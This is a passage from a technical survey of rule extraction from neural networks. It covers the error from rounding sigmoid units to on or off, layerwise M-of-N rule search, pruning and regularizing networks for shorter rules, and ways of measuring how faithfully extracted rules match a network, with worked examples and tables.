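The staircase needs many more rules when there are more features. Comparing x₁ with the average of two other features takes a grid of 17 × 17 = 289 rules for 99% agreement, and comparing it with the average of three takes 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for functions whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. For a given error, the complexity of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of input features. The rules for Thrun's five-joint robot arm had the same problem.

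### The error from treating a sigmoid as on or off

Counting rules assumes that each unit is a clean switch. A sigmoid unit isn't, and rounding its activation to 0 or 1 introduces an error that depends only on its pre-activation z. If z is negative, rounding replaces σ(z) with 0, so the error is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z is positive, rounding replaces σ(z) with 1, and the error is 1 − σ(z) = 1/(1 + eᶻ). Both cases have the same formula:

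rounding error = 1/(1 + e^|z|)

The error is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.27 at ±1, 0.12 at ±2 and 0.018 at ±4. It falls below 0.01 only when |z| is above about 4.6.

The next layer multiplies each error by the unit's outgoing weight. Whether this changes the answer depends on the output's margin, meaning the distance of the output sum from zero. If the hidden units have outgoing weights v₁, v₂, … and pre-activations z₁, z₂, …, the answer is safe as long as

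|v₁|/(1 + e^|z₁|) + |v₂|/(1 + e^|z₂|) + … < margin

When one of a and b is on and one of c and d is on, the hidden units h1 and h2 in the example network have pre-activations of −0.5 and −2, which give activations of 0.378 and 0.119. Rounding h1 down to 0 removes 6 × 0.378 = 2.27 from the output sum, and rounding h2 down to 0 adds 4 × 0.119 = 0.48. The sum drops by 1.79, from 0.29 to −1.50. This error is about six times the original margin of 0.29, and it changes the answer from yes to no.

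The same calculation for every kind of input explains why the on/off rules matched the network on only 10 of the 16 inputs.

| Ones among a, b | Ones among c, d | Number of inputs | Largest possible rounding error | Margin | On/off answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.50 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.54 | 1.91 | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 4.74 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.79 | yes |
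| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.74 | 0.29 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.09 | 0.64 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 3.77 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.65 | 3.85 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.94 | yes |

In this network, the rules fail exactly where the largest possible error exceeds the margin. In other networks, the rules won't always fail there, because errors from different units can cancel. But a larger network has more units that can contribute errors, and inputs near its decision boundary always have small margins.

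An on/off description is less accurate for ReLU units, because an active unit can output any positive number and the description discards that value.

A network can avoid rounding errors if its pre-activations never come near zero, which standard training does not ensure. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) achieves this by limiting the weights to −6, 0 and 6. When every input is −1 or 1, a unit that represents a conjunction has a pre-activation of 6 if all its conditions hold, and −6 or lower if any of them fails. The unit therefore translates exactly into true-or-false logic.

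### Many small weights and distributed concepts

A short rule for a unit keeps the inputs with large weights and drops the rest. This is safe if the dropped inputs can never tip the balance, as in Towell and Shavlik's example with four small weights, but small weights can add up. Suppose 100 inputs each have a weight of 0.2 and are independently on half the time. Their total contribution averages 10, and adjusting the threshold can take care of that. But it also varies around the average, with a standard deviation of

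0.2 × √100 / 2 = 1

A single input with a weight of 2 would cause as much variation as the 100 small inputs combined. Dropping the small inputs because each looks negligible would therefore ignore as much variation as dropping that one clearly important input, but a rule that includes them all is no longer short.

The opposite problem occurs in a distributed representation, where many units share one concept. Suppose a concept is present when most units in a group are on, and each unit is on half the time, independently of the others. In a group of three, each unit agrees with the concept in 75% of cases. In a group of 101, each agrees in only 54%, close to chance, although the whole group still determines the concept. If the concept is instead that exactly one of two units is on, each unit agrees with it half the time and gives no information about it by itself.

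A decompositional method that writes one rule per unit may therefore describe every unit correctly even though no single rule matches the concept. The concept appears only after the rules are combined, and combining them makes them long.

### A layer-by-layer search for short rules

The counts above show what can happen, but trained networks might not compute anything as awkward as parity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested how well short rules describe the units of real networks. They searched for M-of-N rules as follows:

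1. Choose a cut-off for the unit to be explained, so that knowing whether its activation is above or below the cut-off gives as much information as possible about the network's answer.
2. Choose a cut-off for each of the unit's inputs in the same way, this time to give as much information as possible about the unit. Negate the condition if the weight is negative.
3. Sort the inputs by the size of their weights. For every N, test all M-of-N rules on the N inputs with the largest weights.
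4. Keep the rule with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree. The complexity is the number of conditions in the rule's conjunctive form, M × C(N, M), on a logarithmic scale from 0 for a single condition to 1 for the most complex M-of-N rule the layer allows. Raising β favours simpler rules.

Sorting reduces the search to 8,256 rules for a unit with 128 inputs. Odense proves that the best M-of-N rule is among them if the inputs are binary and all combinations are equally likely. If the inputs are correlated, the search may miss it.

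Odense's thesis works through one unit of an image classifier that sees a patch of 5 × 5 pixels:

| Rule | Conditions in conjunctive form | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 60 | 0.227 | 6.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 12 | 0.138 | 7.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 6 | 0.099 | 10.0% |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 33.0% |

The most accurate of these rules ignores 19 of the 25 pixels. Simplifying it further raises the error only slightly at first, but the last step more than triples it.

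The main experiment used three networks that recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each has two convolutional layers, in which every unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, followed by a layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. One network used ReLUs in the convolutional layers, and another used tanh, an S-shaped function that ranges from −1 to 1. The third network's hidden layers were first trained as an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its own input, before the network was trained to recognize digits. For each layer, the researchers supplied the true activations of the layer below, so errors couldn't build up from layer to layer.

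In the ReLU and tanh networks, only the output layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. The layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe, and even complex rules did not bring its error down to the level of the other layers. Odense and d'Avila Garcez attribute this to many inputs that are individually too weak to be included in a rule but have a significant effect together. The best achievable error in each layer was about the same for ReLU and tanh, but the tanh network reached it with much simpler rules. They suggest this is because tanh levels off at both ends, which leaves fewer inputs with a small effect. The rounding formula is consistent with this explanation, since a unit on the flat part of its curve behaves almost like a switch.

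The autoencoder showed the opposite pattern. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe than those of the other two networks, but no rules of any complexity described its output layer accurately. This result contradicts the paper's abstract, which lists autoencoders among the successes.

For the output layers of networks trained in the ordinary way on three image datasets, the search found:

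| Dataset | Accuracy, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Olivetti (faces of 40 people) | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the network's own output units. On MNIST, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to more than 10²⁷ conditions in conjunctive form, and 0.06 to about 200, so giving up less than one percentage point of accuracy makes the rules far shorter. However, the accuracy figures overstate how good the rules are. If each rule predicts whether the network will choose one particular class, a rule that always answers no is already right about 90% of the time with ten classes, and 97.5% with 40.

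How closely the rules match the network also depends on the images. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 digits to mislead the MNIST network, which misclassified all of them. When they replaced its output layer with the most complex set of rules, the network classified 376 correctly, so the rules disagreed with the original layer on at least 376 images.

Odense didn't join the layers' rules into one description of the whole network, because errors in one layer would carry over into the next. If a rule has six conditions and each is wrong 6% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right only 69% of the time.

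### Whether the rule language is to blame

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tentatively conclude that extracting rules from hidden layers may be impractical. But perhaps the hidden units only look complicated because M-of-N rules with a single cut-off per input are the wrong kind of rule to describe them. The number of rules needed can depend heavily on the kind of rule used. For example, "at least 10 of 20" takes 184,756 conjunctive rules but only one M-of-N rule, and x₁ > x₂ takes 25 approximate rules but only one exact oblique rule.

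They checked this only on small networks, by comparing their search with CORELS, an algorithm that provably finds the best rule list for a given penalty on complexity. At similar complexity, the M-of-N rules were at most about three percentage points less accurate. But CORELS received the same on/off conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much information the cut-offs had already discarded. CORELS also ran out of memory on a DNA network with 25 hidden units, so the larger networks remain unchecked.

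Odense accepts part of the objection. A unit can compute functions that no M-of-N rule expresses, and the thesis concludes that internal layers might need finer divisions of the activations, conditions on patterns across several units, or very complex rules. Finer divisions can help in the example network. With a single cut at 0.5, h2 means "c and d". Adding a cut at 0.05 creates a middle range that means "exactly one of c and d", which no single cut could express. The programs that *xDNN(ASP)* extracts can make more than one cut per unit, but they were still much less accurate than the network when three features interacted.

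Other recent work replaces two-valued logic with fuzzy logic. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* argues that approximation is unavoidable in two-valued logic because a weighted sum is not, in general, a true-or-false operation. If a unit's weights are all −1, 0 or 1, its bias is a suitable integer and its activation function cuts values off at 0 and 1, the unit computes an "and" or an "or" of Łukasiewicz logic exactly. However, the weights have to become integers during training, so this doesn't help with an ordinary network that is already trained. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) removes that restriction by proving that neural networks in general have the same expressive power as certain fuzzy logics. The resulting formulas aren't necessarily short, though. The paper's formula for a small network with two inputs already nests several operators inside one another.

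*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports more direct evidence against the pessimistic conclusion. In every layer of its network, one rule per class, built from conditions on hidden units, consistently explained the layer's behaviour. But these rules predict the class from a layer's units, while Odense and d'Avila Garcez tried to predict each unit from the layer below. Both results can be true, because the class may be clear from a layer's units even if the individual units have no simple description.

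Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, whatever language the explanation is written in. Rao measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. The proof takes only a few lines, because an explanation that matched the model on every input would compute the same function and so be equally complex by this measure. The theorem is a weaker argument against rule extraction than it sounds, because it concerns the function rather than the number of weights, and a large network can compute a simple function. The explanation may also differ from the model on only one input.

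A counting argument in the same paper shows that a new language can make some functions shorter to express, but not all of them. Fewer than 2^1,001 functions have a program of 1,000 bits or less, but there are 2^1,048,576 yes/no functions of 20 binary features, so almost all of them lack a short exact description, whatever the language. The argument doesn't settle whether the functions that networks learn are among the exceptions, because training doesn't pick functions at random.

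A very flexible language creates a different problem. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) review several exact equivalences between types of network and types of logic, and note that modern systems often represent a statement by a pattern of activations instead of a single unit. But if one may choose freely which patterns stand for which statements, any network can be made to express any set of rules. One simple network they cite computes either "and" or "or", depending on how one groups its states. They would therefore accept only interpretations that relate to the data and help the network learn, but acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out general conditions for this.

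## Pruning or retraining the network to obtain shorter rules

Deleting links from a network, or retraining it with an extra penalty, can produce a network that does the task about as well and has shorter rules. This can help when the original network computes a function that has no short list of rules, because a better extraction method won't help in that case. However, rules extracted from the altered network describe the original only as far as the two networks agree.

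### Two comparisons instead of one

Multiplying all the weights and biases of h1 and h2 in the example network by 20 pushes their activations to within 0.0001 of 0 or 1. SUBSET's rules then match the altered network on all 16 inputs, whereas they matched the original network on only 10. But the altered network agrees with the original on only 10 inputs, so the error now comes from altering the network instead of from extracting the rules.

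The table compares this change with two others. In each case, the rules match the altered network perfectly.

| Change to the example network | Rule for yes | Conditions in conjunctive form | Altered network agrees with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the five exact rules | 14 | 16 of 16 |
| Remove h2 | a and b, or one of them with at least one of c and d | 10 | 14 of 16 |
| Multiply weights and biases of h1 and h2 by 20 | a and b, or one of them with both c and d | 8 | 10 of 16 |
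| Remove inputs c and d | a and b | 2 | 12 of 16 |

Anyone who alters a network before extracting rules should therefore report how often the rules agree with the altered network and how often the altered network agrees with the original. If both figures are 98% on the same inputs, the rules agree with the original on at least 96%. Wherever the rules and the original differ, either the rules differ from the altered network or the altered network differs from the original. Each happens on 2% of inputs, so together they cover at most 4%. In general,

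agreement of rules with original ≥ (agreement of rules with altered network) + (agreement of altered network with original) − 1

With two classes, the true figure here can be anywhere from 96% to 100%, because two disagreements on the same input cancel out. If the original network is still available, comparing the rules with it directly gives the exact figure.

Similar accuracy is no substitute for the second comparison, since the two networks may make their mistakes on different inputs.

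### Removing inputs and links

RxREN is a rule extraction method that begins by removing inputs. Chakraborty, Biswas and Purkayastha (2018), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Network Using Input Data Ranges Recursively*, use its pruning procedure in their own method:

1. Leave out one input at a time and count how many correctly classified training examples the network now gets wrong.
2. Find the lowest count and remove every input that has it.
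3. If accuracy on the training set has not fallen, keep the smaller network and start again. Otherwise, put the inputs back and stop.

RxREN then writes rules that give a range of values for each remaining input, so a rule from a network with five inputs left can test at most five features. Pruning inputs can also greatly reduce extraction time. Without it, DeepRED never finished extracting rules from the MNIST network.

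On the example network, the procedure removes nothing. If the network's own answers count as correct, leaving out any one input causes four errors. All four inputs tie for the fewest errors, and removing them all would cut accuracy from 100% to 50%.

After pruning, Chakraborty and colleagues retrain the network with a very steep activation function, which makes the hidden activations practically −1 or 1. They retrain only on examples that the pruned network classifies correctly, so there is little reason to expect the rules to reproduce the original network's mistakes.

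Setiono removes individual links instead. He trains the network with a penalty on large weights. He then deletes a link from an input to a hidden unit if its weight, multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight, is close to zero for every output. If no link qualifies, he deletes the one with the smallest product. He retrains the network after each round and stops when its error becomes too high.

In the example network, these products are 24 for the links from a and b to h1, 16 for those from c and d to h2, and 9 for those from c and d to h1. Deleting the two links with a product of 9 leaves the rule "a and b" and changes four answers, at least before retraining. Deleting h2 changes only two answers, although its links have larger products. The size of a weight is therefore only a rough guide to its effect. MofN also alters the network when it averages weights, and this carries the same risk.

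### Retraining hidden units to be on or off

González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, combined link removal with a penalty on undecided units. Their units have activations from −1 to 1. For each unit, they take the average size of its activation over the training data, ignoring the sign. With this average written as m and a target of 0.99, the penalty is

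0.99 × log(0.99/m) + 0.01 × log(0.01/(1 − m))

The penalty is zero when m is 0.99, about 0.07 when m is 0.9, and about 0.64 when m is 0.5. The researchers increase the weight of the penalty step by step until accuracy falls, then go back one step. Since the penalty depends on an average, it can be zero even when a unit has an activation of 0 on one input in a hundred.

They tested this on networks that had learned 20 logical formulas perfectly. Removing links could lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a pruned network still agreed with the original on at least 99% of inputs. Because the original networks made no errors, the rules' accuracy equals their agreement with the original network.

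DeepRED extracted much more compact rules between the layers of pruned networks than between those of unpruned ones. For one formula with six features, pruning reduced the rules for the first hidden layer from 11 rules with 35 conditions to five rules with eight conditions. Both sets lead to the correct formula, but the larger set does so much less directly.

When the researchers only pruned the network, the remaining units had to perform more of the computation, and their activations spread more evenly over the range. A single cut at zero therefore no longer described the activations, and accuracy fell clearly. When the researchers also used the penalty, they could remove considerably fewer links, but one cut per unit was enough and accuracy did not change significantly.

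Altering the networks also helped the rules generalize. With a quarter of the inputs available for extraction, rules from pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on the remaining inputs for 16 of the 20 formulas. Rules from unaltered networks were not significantly better than C4.5. No variant did better than guessing on parity, the problem that had motivated the work.

Huynh's *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation* uses a different penalty, which pushes the hidden activations for different inputs further apart. On four datasets, this gave fewer rules without lowering accuracy.

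### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Small weights don't guarantee short rules, so Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, penalize the length of the rules themselves. Their method, tree regularization, trains a decision tree to imitate the network and counts how many tests the tree needs per input on average. Training then minimizes

prediction error + λ × average path length

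where a larger λ gives shorter trees. For the example network, a tree that tests a, then b, then c and d where necessary has an average path length of 3. Removing h2 lowers this to 2.75, and removing inputs c and d lowers it to 1.5.

The tree's path length is not a smooth function of the network's weights, so backpropagation can't use it directly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small MLP to estimate the path length from the weights, using 50 to 100 weight settings for which they have grown the actual tree.

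Tree regularization was demonstrated on an MLP with two inputs, but the main tests used recurrent networks, which process sequences. On an artificial task, it reached an AUC of about 90% with an average path length of 10, while penalties on the weights needed an average path length of more than 25 to reach the same AUC. On medical and speech tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. An intensive-care doctor found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure, which prompted questions about what the data had left out.

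The AUC figures are for the networks, not the trees that imitate them. For deaths in hospital, the tree's prediction differs from its network's on 19% of test cases. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the regularized networks' predictions match those of unregularized ones.

*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) describes a later variant that divides the inputs into regions and penalizes only the region with the longest average path. This keeps training from oversimplifying the easy regions while leaving a difficult one complex.

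Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, avoid the second network. Their penalty comes straight from the weight matrix W of each layer, summed over the layers:

λ₁ × (sum of all weights, ignoring sign) + λ₂ × (sum of all entries of WᵀW − I, ignoring sign)

The first term drives weights to zero, so each unit depends on few features and its boundary lines up with the single-feature tests of a tree. The second term is smallest when the units' weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which discourages units from testing the same thing. In the example network, h1 and h2 overlap only in c and d, so this term would push the two weights of 1.5 in h1 towards zero.

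Schaaf and colleagues chose the shortest tree whose network still performed as well as an unregularized one. Fidelity rose from 81% with unregularized networks to 92% for predicting which diabetes patients return to hospital, and from 89% to 94% for predicting who survived the Titanic. On the other six tasks, fidelity changed by −1 to +4 percentage points. Training was 30 to 70 times faster than with tree regularization, which they couldn't get to work on the larger datasets. But on the two-input task that Wu and colleagues used, only tree regularization gave an accurate network with a short tree.

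They also trained ten networks from different random starting weights and checked how often all ten trees gave the same answer.

| Task | Average path length | Fidelity | Test cases where all ten trees agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 7.9 | 91% | 100% |
| Titanic | 2.4 | 98% | 70% |
| Income | 39 | 95% | 92% |
| Income | 1.7 | 100% | 82% |
| Diabetes | 57 | 96% | 87% |
| Diabetes | 3.9 | 100% | 84% |

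A stronger penalty gives shorter trees with higher fidelity, partly because a nearly trivial network is easy to imitate. But the trees' predictions then depend more on the network's random initialisation. On the Titanic data, the ten short trees disagree on 30% of the passengers, even though each matches its own network almost perfectly. A short tree may also be uninformative. For example, one tree for poisonous mushrooms tests only whether the mushroom has no odour.

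### Designs with built-in rules: Łukasiewicz networks and Bern2Edge

Two designs from 2026 make the network's units easier to translate into rules. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, training pushes every weight toward −1, 0 or 1. One technique rounds the weights when the network computes an answer but adjusts the unrounded values during training. Another penalizes the size of the weights and adds the penalty w²(1 − w²), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and positive in between. A third uses a faster-converging training algorithm and links that skip a layer, but it produced whole-number weights in only 39 of 60 runs.

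The bias must fit too. A unit with three weights of 1 is an "and" if its bias is −2 and an "or" if its bias is 0. With a bias of −1 it is neither, and for inputs of 0 or 1 it computes "at least 2 of 3". The extraction procedure tries to split such a unit into smaller ones and keeps the closest formula it finds. If every unit fits, the formula is guaranteed to equal the network. This happened only once in the experiments, with a two-feature formula that was 97.2% accurate on the third of the MONK's problems.

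The guarantee greatly reduced accuracy. On the first two MONK's problems, which Alexander and Mozer's rules solved perfectly, the best of the three techniques averaged 60.0% and 70.4%. On five of the six datasets, the penalty produced networks that gave every input the same answer. The paper also presents a heart-disease formula that is 85.0% accurate, but its results table lists 60.0% for all ten runs of that technique. Either the formula comes from another run or one of the figures is wrong.

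El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, start from an ordinary trained network, the teacher, and train a smaller student to imitate it. The student's units have a learned activation function, a Bernstein polynomial. For degree 3, it is

c₀(1 − t)³ + 3c₁t(1 − t)² + 3c₂t²(1 − t) + c₃t³

where t is the position of the pre-activation within a fixed range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and training sets the four coefficients. Bern2Edge cuts the range where this curve turns or changes its direction of bending, and at evenly spaced points. Each interval of a first-layer unit gives an oblique condition:

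lower limit ≤ weighted sum of the inputs + bias ≤ upper limit

The program combines up to two or three such conditions into a rule and assigns it the student's most common answer among the training examples the rule covers. It then selects a small set of rules that covers most of the data, and a small decision tree covers the rest.

The turning and bending points follow exactly from the coefficients, but the rules only approximate the student because their conclusions are majority answers on training data and Bern2Edge drops the smaller weights from each condition. On the MAGIC task from particle physics, 44 Bern2Edge rules agreed with the student on 91.8% of cases and were 84.4% accurate. ECLAIRE needed 396 rules to reach 84.6% accuracy, but each of its conditions tests only one feature, while a Bern2Edge condition can add up three.

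El-Din and colleagues give ECLAIRE's fidelity as 89.4%, although Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported 87.4% for this task. Both figures measure fidelity to the original network, whereas Bern2Edge's fidelity is measured against the student.

The published results give only accuracy for the student and teacher networks. On census data about income, both are 84.6% accurate, so they must agree on at least 69.2% of cases. The real figure is probably much higher because the student learns partly by imitating the teacher, but the rules' agreement with the teacher can't be calculated from these results.

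### When to replace the original network

If the altered network is accurate enough, it is often better to replace the original with it. How closely the two agree then no longer matters for future decisions. Wu and colleagues point out that training can often produce several networks of similar accuracy, so there may be no reason to keep the one that is hardest to explain.

If some loss of accuracy is acceptable, the rules can also replace the network, so that the explanation and the system in use are the same. On the income data, Bern2Edge's rules with their fallback tree are 83.1% accurate, 1.5 percentage points below the teacher. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* cites a similar argument by Cynthia Rudin that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models.

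Pruning or retraining doesn't help someone who needs to explain the original network, because the altered network may no longer make the same mistakes. A hospital that has to justify last year's diagnoses needs rules for the network that made them, and so does a developer who wants to know why that network fails on certain patients. In these cases, a longer list of rules for the original network, or an exact rule for the single case in dispute, is more useful than a short list for the altered one.

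## Measuring how often the rules agree with the network

An exact conversion agrees with its network by construction. Other methods require running the rules and the network on the same inputs and counting how often their answers match. The count depends on which inputs are used, and a single percentage doesn't show where the rules and the network disagree.

### What goes into a fidelity figure

Give each test input a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Then

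fidelity = total weight of the inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer

With equal weights, this is the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Overall disagreement is then a weighted average of the disagreement in different regions of the input space, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) points out for a similar measure. Regions with many test inputs affect this average the most.

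The rule "yes if a and b, otherwise no" disagrees with the example network only on the four inputs with exactly one of a and b on and exactly one of c and d on. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the rule's fidelity is 75%. If each feature is on only 10% of the time, independently of the others, those four inputs have a combined probability of (2 × 0.1 × 0.9)² = 3.2%, and the rule's fidelity is 96.8%.

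Artificial test inputs are easy to generate, but many of them may be impossible. Burger added random noise to five features of census records, and about 73% of the results broke a physical constraint. Most of these had a negative capital gain or loss. If both values start at zero, noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of cases. Noise with the same correlations as the data did no better. Drawing from the 150 most similar real records caused no violations.

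Some inputs may meet none of the rules' conditions. For example, the rules "if a and b, then yes" and "if neither a nor b, then no" always agree with the network where they apply, but neither applies to the eight inputs with exactly one of a and b on. Their fidelity is 100% if we count only covered inputs, 50% if we count uncovered inputs as disagreements, and 75% if we add a default answer of either yes or no. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists coverage, the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies, as a separate measure. Reporting coverage alongside fidelity removes the ambiguity.

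Rules can also conflict. "If a and b, then yes" and "if c and d, then no" both apply when all four features are on. If the default is "no" when neither rule applies, the rules match the network on 12 inputs when the first has priority and on 11 when the second does. A majority vote, which ECLAIRE uses, would end in a tie.

### Why a high figure can mislead

If the network's answer is no for 95% of inputs, the rule "always no" has 95% fidelity. Burger's remedy is to compare the rules with a simple reference predictor:

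skill = 1 − (disagreement of the rules) / (disagreement of the reference)

Burger measures disagreement by the squared difference between two probabilities, but the formula also works with the share of answers that differ. With "always no" as the reference, rules with 97% fidelity have a skill of 1 − 0.03/0.05 = 0.4, and "always no" itself has a skill of 0.

A related measure, kappa, is among the tests that *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies to simple stand-ins for complex models. It corrects for agreement by chance:

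kappa = (fidelity − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a network outputs yes for 5% of inputs, rules that output yes for a random 5% would agree with it on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of inputs by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.

A high figure can also conceal that the rules miss the network's mistakes. Overall fidelity splits into two parts:

fidelity = accuracy × (agreement where the network is right) + (1 − accuracy) × (agreement where it is wrong)

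Suppose a network is 95% accurate and its rules match 99% of its correct answers but only 20% of its errors. The fidelity is still 95%. The gap between the two rates was even wider in the 1993 DNA experiments, where the promoter rules reproduced only a tenth of the network's errors. Someone who wants to know why a network fails would learn little from such rules. Finding this gap requires the true answers, which aren't needed to calculate fidelity.

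The third problem is that the test data may leave out some of the possible inputs. If it leaves out the four on which the rule "a and b" disagrees with the network, the rule agrees on all 12 inputs tested but on only 12 of the 16 possible inputs. Collecting more data from the same source won't reveal the difference.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) examines a short program meant to describe how a circuit, a part of a language model, chooses a quotation mark. Agreement on the examples used to fit or select the program did not guarantee agreement on other inputs. A solver searched a bounded set of inputs and found one on which the two differ. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the circuit chooses a single quotation mark and the program chooses a double one.

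### What a random sample can guarantee

Even a perfect result on a random sample leaves room for some disagreement. If the rules and the network disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent random inputs is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the rules and the network agree on all n randomly drawn inputs, the true disagreement rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is 1% for 300 inputs and 0.1% for 3,000. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this chance is below 5% whenever p is greater than about 3/n.

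A limit stated with 95% confidence can still be wrong. In the example network, the rule "a and b" fails on four of the 16 inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, 12 random draws have a 0.75¹², or 3.2%, chance of missing all four. The tester would then put the disagreement rate below 22%, the exact limit for 12 draws with no disagreements, when the true rate is 25%.

The bound holds only if the test inputs played no part in extracting or choosing the rules and are a random sample of the cases the claim is about. If a researcher tries 50 rule sets on them and keeps the one with no disagreements, the formula no longer applies. A sample of one hospital's patients gives a bound only for that hospital, because another hospital may have many more patients of a kind that was rare in the sample.

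The same bound applies to any group of inputs, with n as the size of the group. If 5% of 3,000 test inputs get a yes, agreement on all 150 only puts the disagreement rate for yes answers below 2%. If the network makes 30 errors, agreement on all 30 only puts the disagreement rate for errors below about 10%.

### Agreement by class and near the decision boundary

Breaking fidelity down by the network's answer and by its margin (the distance of the output sum from zero) shows where rules fail.

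| Rule for yes (otherwise no) | All inputs | Network's answer is yes | Network's answer is no | Four inputs with the smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 8 of 16 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| a and b | 12 of 16 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| at least 2 of a, b, c, d | 13 of 16 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 4 |

The last two rules' agreement counts differ by only one input, but the rules fail on different inputs. "a and b" misses half of the yes answers, all close calls with a margin of 0.29. The M-of-N rule gets these right but gives a false yes when only c and d are on, where the network's no has the largest margin in the table, 4.74. That error is more serious for someone who wants a rough picture of the network, because the rule gets one of the network's clearest decisions wrong. Errors near the boundary are worse for someone who wants to predict when a small change will flip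 the answer.

Test data often contain few inputs near the decision boundary. Burger trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 50 units to separate two classes of points, then picked 50 places where the network gave one class a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each place, Burger fitted a simple logistic model to imitate the network. The average squared difference between the model's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the chosen place. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close, so they hardly affected the overall average. Compared with a constant prediction, the models' skill was 0.74 overall and 0.26 close to the boundary.

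Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, made disagreement near the boundary their main criterion. They wanted to know when a set of smaller networks, one per class, can replace a classifier. Their margin is the score of the winning class minus the score of the runner-up, and they measure disagreement only on the 20% of test inputs with the smallest margins. To this figure they add an allowance for sampling error. With 95% confidence, it is

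√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)) ≈ 1.36/√n

A replacement passes if the total is at most 10%, every component is at least 30% smaller than the original, and no two components overlap by more than half. The researchers obtain the components by pruning rather than by extracting rules, but the same measure would work for rules.

A small version of the language model BERT passed on a task with 14 classes, with 5.2% disagreement, or 6.4% with the allowance. On news articles with four classes, disagreement was 21.3%, far too high to pass. Two image classifiers failed in every configuration. The paper concludes that language models largely preserve their boundaries, but this conclusion is based on one success in two tasks.

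The failure on news articles would be easy to miss in an ordinary fidelity figure. If the components and the original agreed on all other inputs, 21.3% disagreement on a fifth of the data would be only 4.3% overall.

Even in the successful replacement, the component for one class disagreed with the original on 50.7% of the inputs near the boundary, while the median was 6.8%. Total disagreement stayed low because the final answer comes from comparing all 14 components, which can make up for one another's errors. The researchers would have accepted another pruning method if they had measured only agreement, because its disagreement was just 1%. But its components overlapped by up to 99.4%, so it had produced almost the same network 14 times.

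The margin substitutes for an input's distance from the decision boundary because that distance is hard to compute. But an input with a small margin isn't necessarily close to the boundary. The paper presents the allowance as a bound for inputs that are truly close, but it covers only sampling error, not the error from using the margin instead of distance.

### Shifted data and retrained networks

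Fidelity on one population may not carry over to another. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with networks that predict numbers instead of classes. For each network, Eshbaugh trained a linear surrogate, a linear model that imitates the network's output, and measured its fidelity with a linearity score:

λ = 1 − (mean squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's output)

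A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network exactly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. The table compares this score with R², which is the same measure computed against the true values instead of the network's output.

| Task | λ | R² of the network | R² of the surrogate | R² of a linear model trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
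| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

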